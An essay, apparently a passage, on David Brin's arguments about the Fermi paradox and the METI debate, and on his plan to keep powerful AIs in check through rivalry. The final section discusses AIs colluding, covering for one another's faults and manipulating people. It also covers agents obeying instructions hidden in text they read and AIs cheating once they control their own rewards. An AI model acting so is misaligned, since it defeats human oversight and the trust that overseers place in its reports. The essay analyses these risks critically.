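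Nobody has answered the request, and Brin later treated the silence as evidence. In a 2014 debate he said that if aliens are listening, they have heard the request and are refusing it. That conclusion is too strong, because the silence would be the same if a probe were damaged or frightened, or if there were no probe.

### The case against shouting

METI (messaging extraterrestrial intelligence) means deliberately sending signals to possible aliens, while ordinary SETI (the search for extraterrestrial intelligence) involves only listening. Under a protocol that Brin helped draft, astronomers who detect an alien signal should not reply before international consultation. A second protocol was to cover unprompted messages from humans. Under its draft, the people who control radio telescopes should not make the Earth much more visible until they have discussed their plans in open forums.

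A committee of the International Academy of Astronautics dropped that request. In *Shouting At the Cosmos* (2006), Brin accused a few dozen radio astronomers of gambling with everyone's future. He later resigned from the SETI committees in protest, as did the diplomat Michael Michaud and John Billingham, a former head of NASA's SETI program. Brin insists he objects only to METI without consultation. He argues that if older civilizations are keeping quiet, they may know something we don't.

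Some METI supporters argue that advanced aliens must be altruistic. Brin (2009) replied in *The Dangers of First Contact* that he would find this easier to believe if altruism were more common in nature on Earth.

In 2012, to promote *Existence*, Brin ran a contest in which readers voted for the best answer to the Fermi paradox, and he replied to the leading entries on his blog. One reader proposed that civilizations last too briefly to overlap in time. Brin answered that travel changes the calculation, since a single toilet flush by visitors billions of years ago would have altered life on Earth in ways that geologists would notice. Another reader listed conditions that might make the Earth unusual, such as its large moon. Brin replied that the Galaxy may have a trillion planets, so it would take six independent conditions, each ruling out 99% of planets, to leave only one.

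Brin's favorite explanation of the Fermi paradox that year was gentler than deadly probes. He told Lightspeed that Earth, which orbits near the inner edge of the Sun's habitable zone, may have an unusually large amount of dry land. If so, the intelligent species on most worlds with life would resemble dolphins or squid and could never build a starship.

Two years later Brin debated METI with three scholars in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. He opened with another explanation of the silence: most intelligent species fall into feudalism, and their ruling castes suppress the science needed for interstellar travel. The anthropologist Jerome Barkow replied that a species whose young hatch alone, without knowing who their parents are, could hardly develop inherited rank. One such species would be enough to refute the explanation under Brin's own rule.

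The psychologist Douglas Vakoch, then at the SETI Institute, made the main case for sending messages. He argued that any civilization we contact will probably be much older than ours and more practiced at communicating. If it is better at writing messages that strangers can understand, it should also be better at reading them, so we should send the first message. Vakoch also thought silence gave little protection. Extrapolating three centuries of progress in radio telescopes gives a receiver that could detect Earth's television signals from 500 light-years away, and aliens able to travel here would presumably have one at least as good. Perhaps they already know about us and their rules allow them to answer only a deliberate call.

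Brin called this the first cogent argument for METI and then rejected it. An advanced civilization could easily send pings to every planet with an atmosphere that suggests life, which would show newcomers that it was safe to answer. Nobody has detected any. Aliens who already watch us can read his letter on the Web, so they don't need a powerful radio beam. Brin can invite lurkers and oppose METI without contradicting himself because a probe in the Solar System could already hear us, whereas a beam adds to the risk from listeners around other stars.

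Brin has the stronger argument on whether those listeners already know about us. Humans have been broadcasting for about a century, and radio travels at the speed of light, so no one more than about 100 light-years away can have heard us, however good their receivers are. Vakoch's point holds better for the nearest stars, but a beam sent there would also gain us less, since aliens with such receivers could find us without it.

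The economist Robin Hanson sided with Brin and added that if each group may decide for itself whether to transmit, the groups most optimistic about aliens will send messages, even if most people think it unwise. He also worried about accidental signals. The Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico cost about $10 million a year and transmitted 2% of the time, so the world was spending roughly two billionths of its income on the transmissions. Hanson took this as a rough measure of what they were worth. By that measure, even a one-in-a-billion chance that they would eventually lead aliens to destroy us was too great a risk.

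Vakoch agreed that anyone planning to transmit should encourage international discussion. But he doubted that a body like the United Nations would take up the subject before anyone had found aliens, and he noted that the academy's committee had voted three times against requiring consultation. Brin replied that METI supporters had packed the meetings. Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute feared that consultation would end in a permanent ban, because no level of risk would be acceptable when the worst outcome is extinction. Brin responded by citing the Asilomar process, in which geneticists paused risky experiments, agreed on safety rules and then resumed work.

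### Rival machine minds

The precedent of the 1975 Asilomar moratorium is harder to apply to AI. The moratorium worked because the field had only a few important players, all of them known, according to Metro Silicon Valley's *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*. AI has many players, some of them secret, and trillions of dollars are at stake. Brin's own proposals for AI rely more on rivalry than on restraint.

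Brin has long described future AIs as children. According to his page of short fiction, one interlude in *Existence* describes how humans will keep their "machine mind" offspring loyal. He made a fuller proposal in a 2023 essay for *WIRED*, "Give Every AI a Soul – or Else". In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) writes that people usually imagine AI as a corporation's slave, a blob that spreads everywhere, or a single all-powerful ruler like Skynet in the *Terminator* films. He thinks all three lead to disaster. His alternative is for the most powerful AIs to exist as separate individuals, each of which can say "I am me" and answer for what it does.

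Brin's plan is to give the top AIs incentives to become individuals, because a blob cannot have rivals. He would reward them for exposing one another's faults, perhaps with computer memory and processing time. Those that grow more capable and behave well could reproduce by splitting into smaller AIs, so that none becomes too big to compete fairly. He bases the plan on markets, democracy, science, courts and sports, where rivals catch one another cheating. In *Ah, the Unabomber*, he credits the same mutual accountability with ending 6,000 years of feudalism.

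He has developed the plan in later writing. Brin (2025), in *Macro-Consciousness*, says his book on AI will offer what might be the only way to give AIs a reason to behave well. The post also discusses the old science fiction hope that everyone will merge into one great mind. In his novel *Earth*, he had tried to show that a planet could have a shared mind without suppressing individuals. In January 2026, in *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities*, he compared the competition he wants among AIs to that between lawyers, businesses or scientists.

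Brin's *AIlien Minds* (2026) followed in March. He published it himself because he expected it to be obsolete by the time a regular publisher brought it out, and he updates it almost monthly. BIEN's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Basic Income (BI)* (2026), a review from a network that promotes basic income, recommends the book as a guide to surviving and flourishing.

In an interview that month, Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), Brin called for a unique digital license for every AI agent and for "white hat" AIs to fight the bad ones. He also criticized the industry for failing to separate data from commands. This failure affects his own plan because an agent that reads a stranger's text may obey instructions hidden in it. A license would then identify the agent that did the damage but not the person who caused it.

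The most serious objection is that rival AIs might do better by covering for one another. Brin observes in his online summary of *AiLIEN MINDS* that AIs collude and manipulate when they can act on their own. He uses this to argue against people who hope to teach AIs ethics, but it counts just as much against a plan that needs AIs to inform on each other.

A simple model shows how large the rewards would have to be. Suppose two AIs each gain an amount s every day by hiding the other's faults, and the chance that this arrangement lasts another day is d. Staying silent is worth s / (1 − d) in total. If reporting the other AI ends the arrangement, an AI gains by reporting only when the reward is larger than that. With d at 99%, the reward must exceed 100 days of gains from collusion.

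Conspiracies become more fragile as they grow. If 100 AIs each have an independent 1% chance of informing on the others, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Brin's rule of non-exclusiveness supports his plan here, since one AI that behaves differently can break the silence. But 100 copies of the same model would tend to make the same choice, even if each had its own license number. The plan needs AIs that really differ, which probably means different makers and different training.

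The probes in "Lungfish" differed in that way, and they fought. Brin's 2023 post does not mention the story, but the story is a useful test of his proposal because it shows rivalry among distinct individuals with no one to enforce rules. A reader of his blog raised the same worry, that competition among AIs could become an arms race, and said that competitive games need rules and referees. Brin agreed completely. He had made a similar point in the 2014 debate, asking readers to imagine a sports league with no rules, in which the strongest players could all join one team.

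Humans could referee as long as they control the memory and processors that serve as rewards, but it is much less clear what would keep the competition fair once AIs could get these for themselves. Brin admits that some AIs will try to cheat, perhaps in ways he cannot imagine. "But there comes a point when you must trust your children," he writes. He hopes that higher minds will see the benefits of fair competition and improve on it.

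Michael Anissimov, a writer on AI, had challenged that hope years earlier, in reply to another piece by Brin. Anissimov, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Mind Children*, thought it somewhat anthropomorphic to assume that AIs would care about such an invitation. He argued that human children come with much of human nature already in place, whereas an AI might fully understand why fair competition is good for everyone and still not want to take part.
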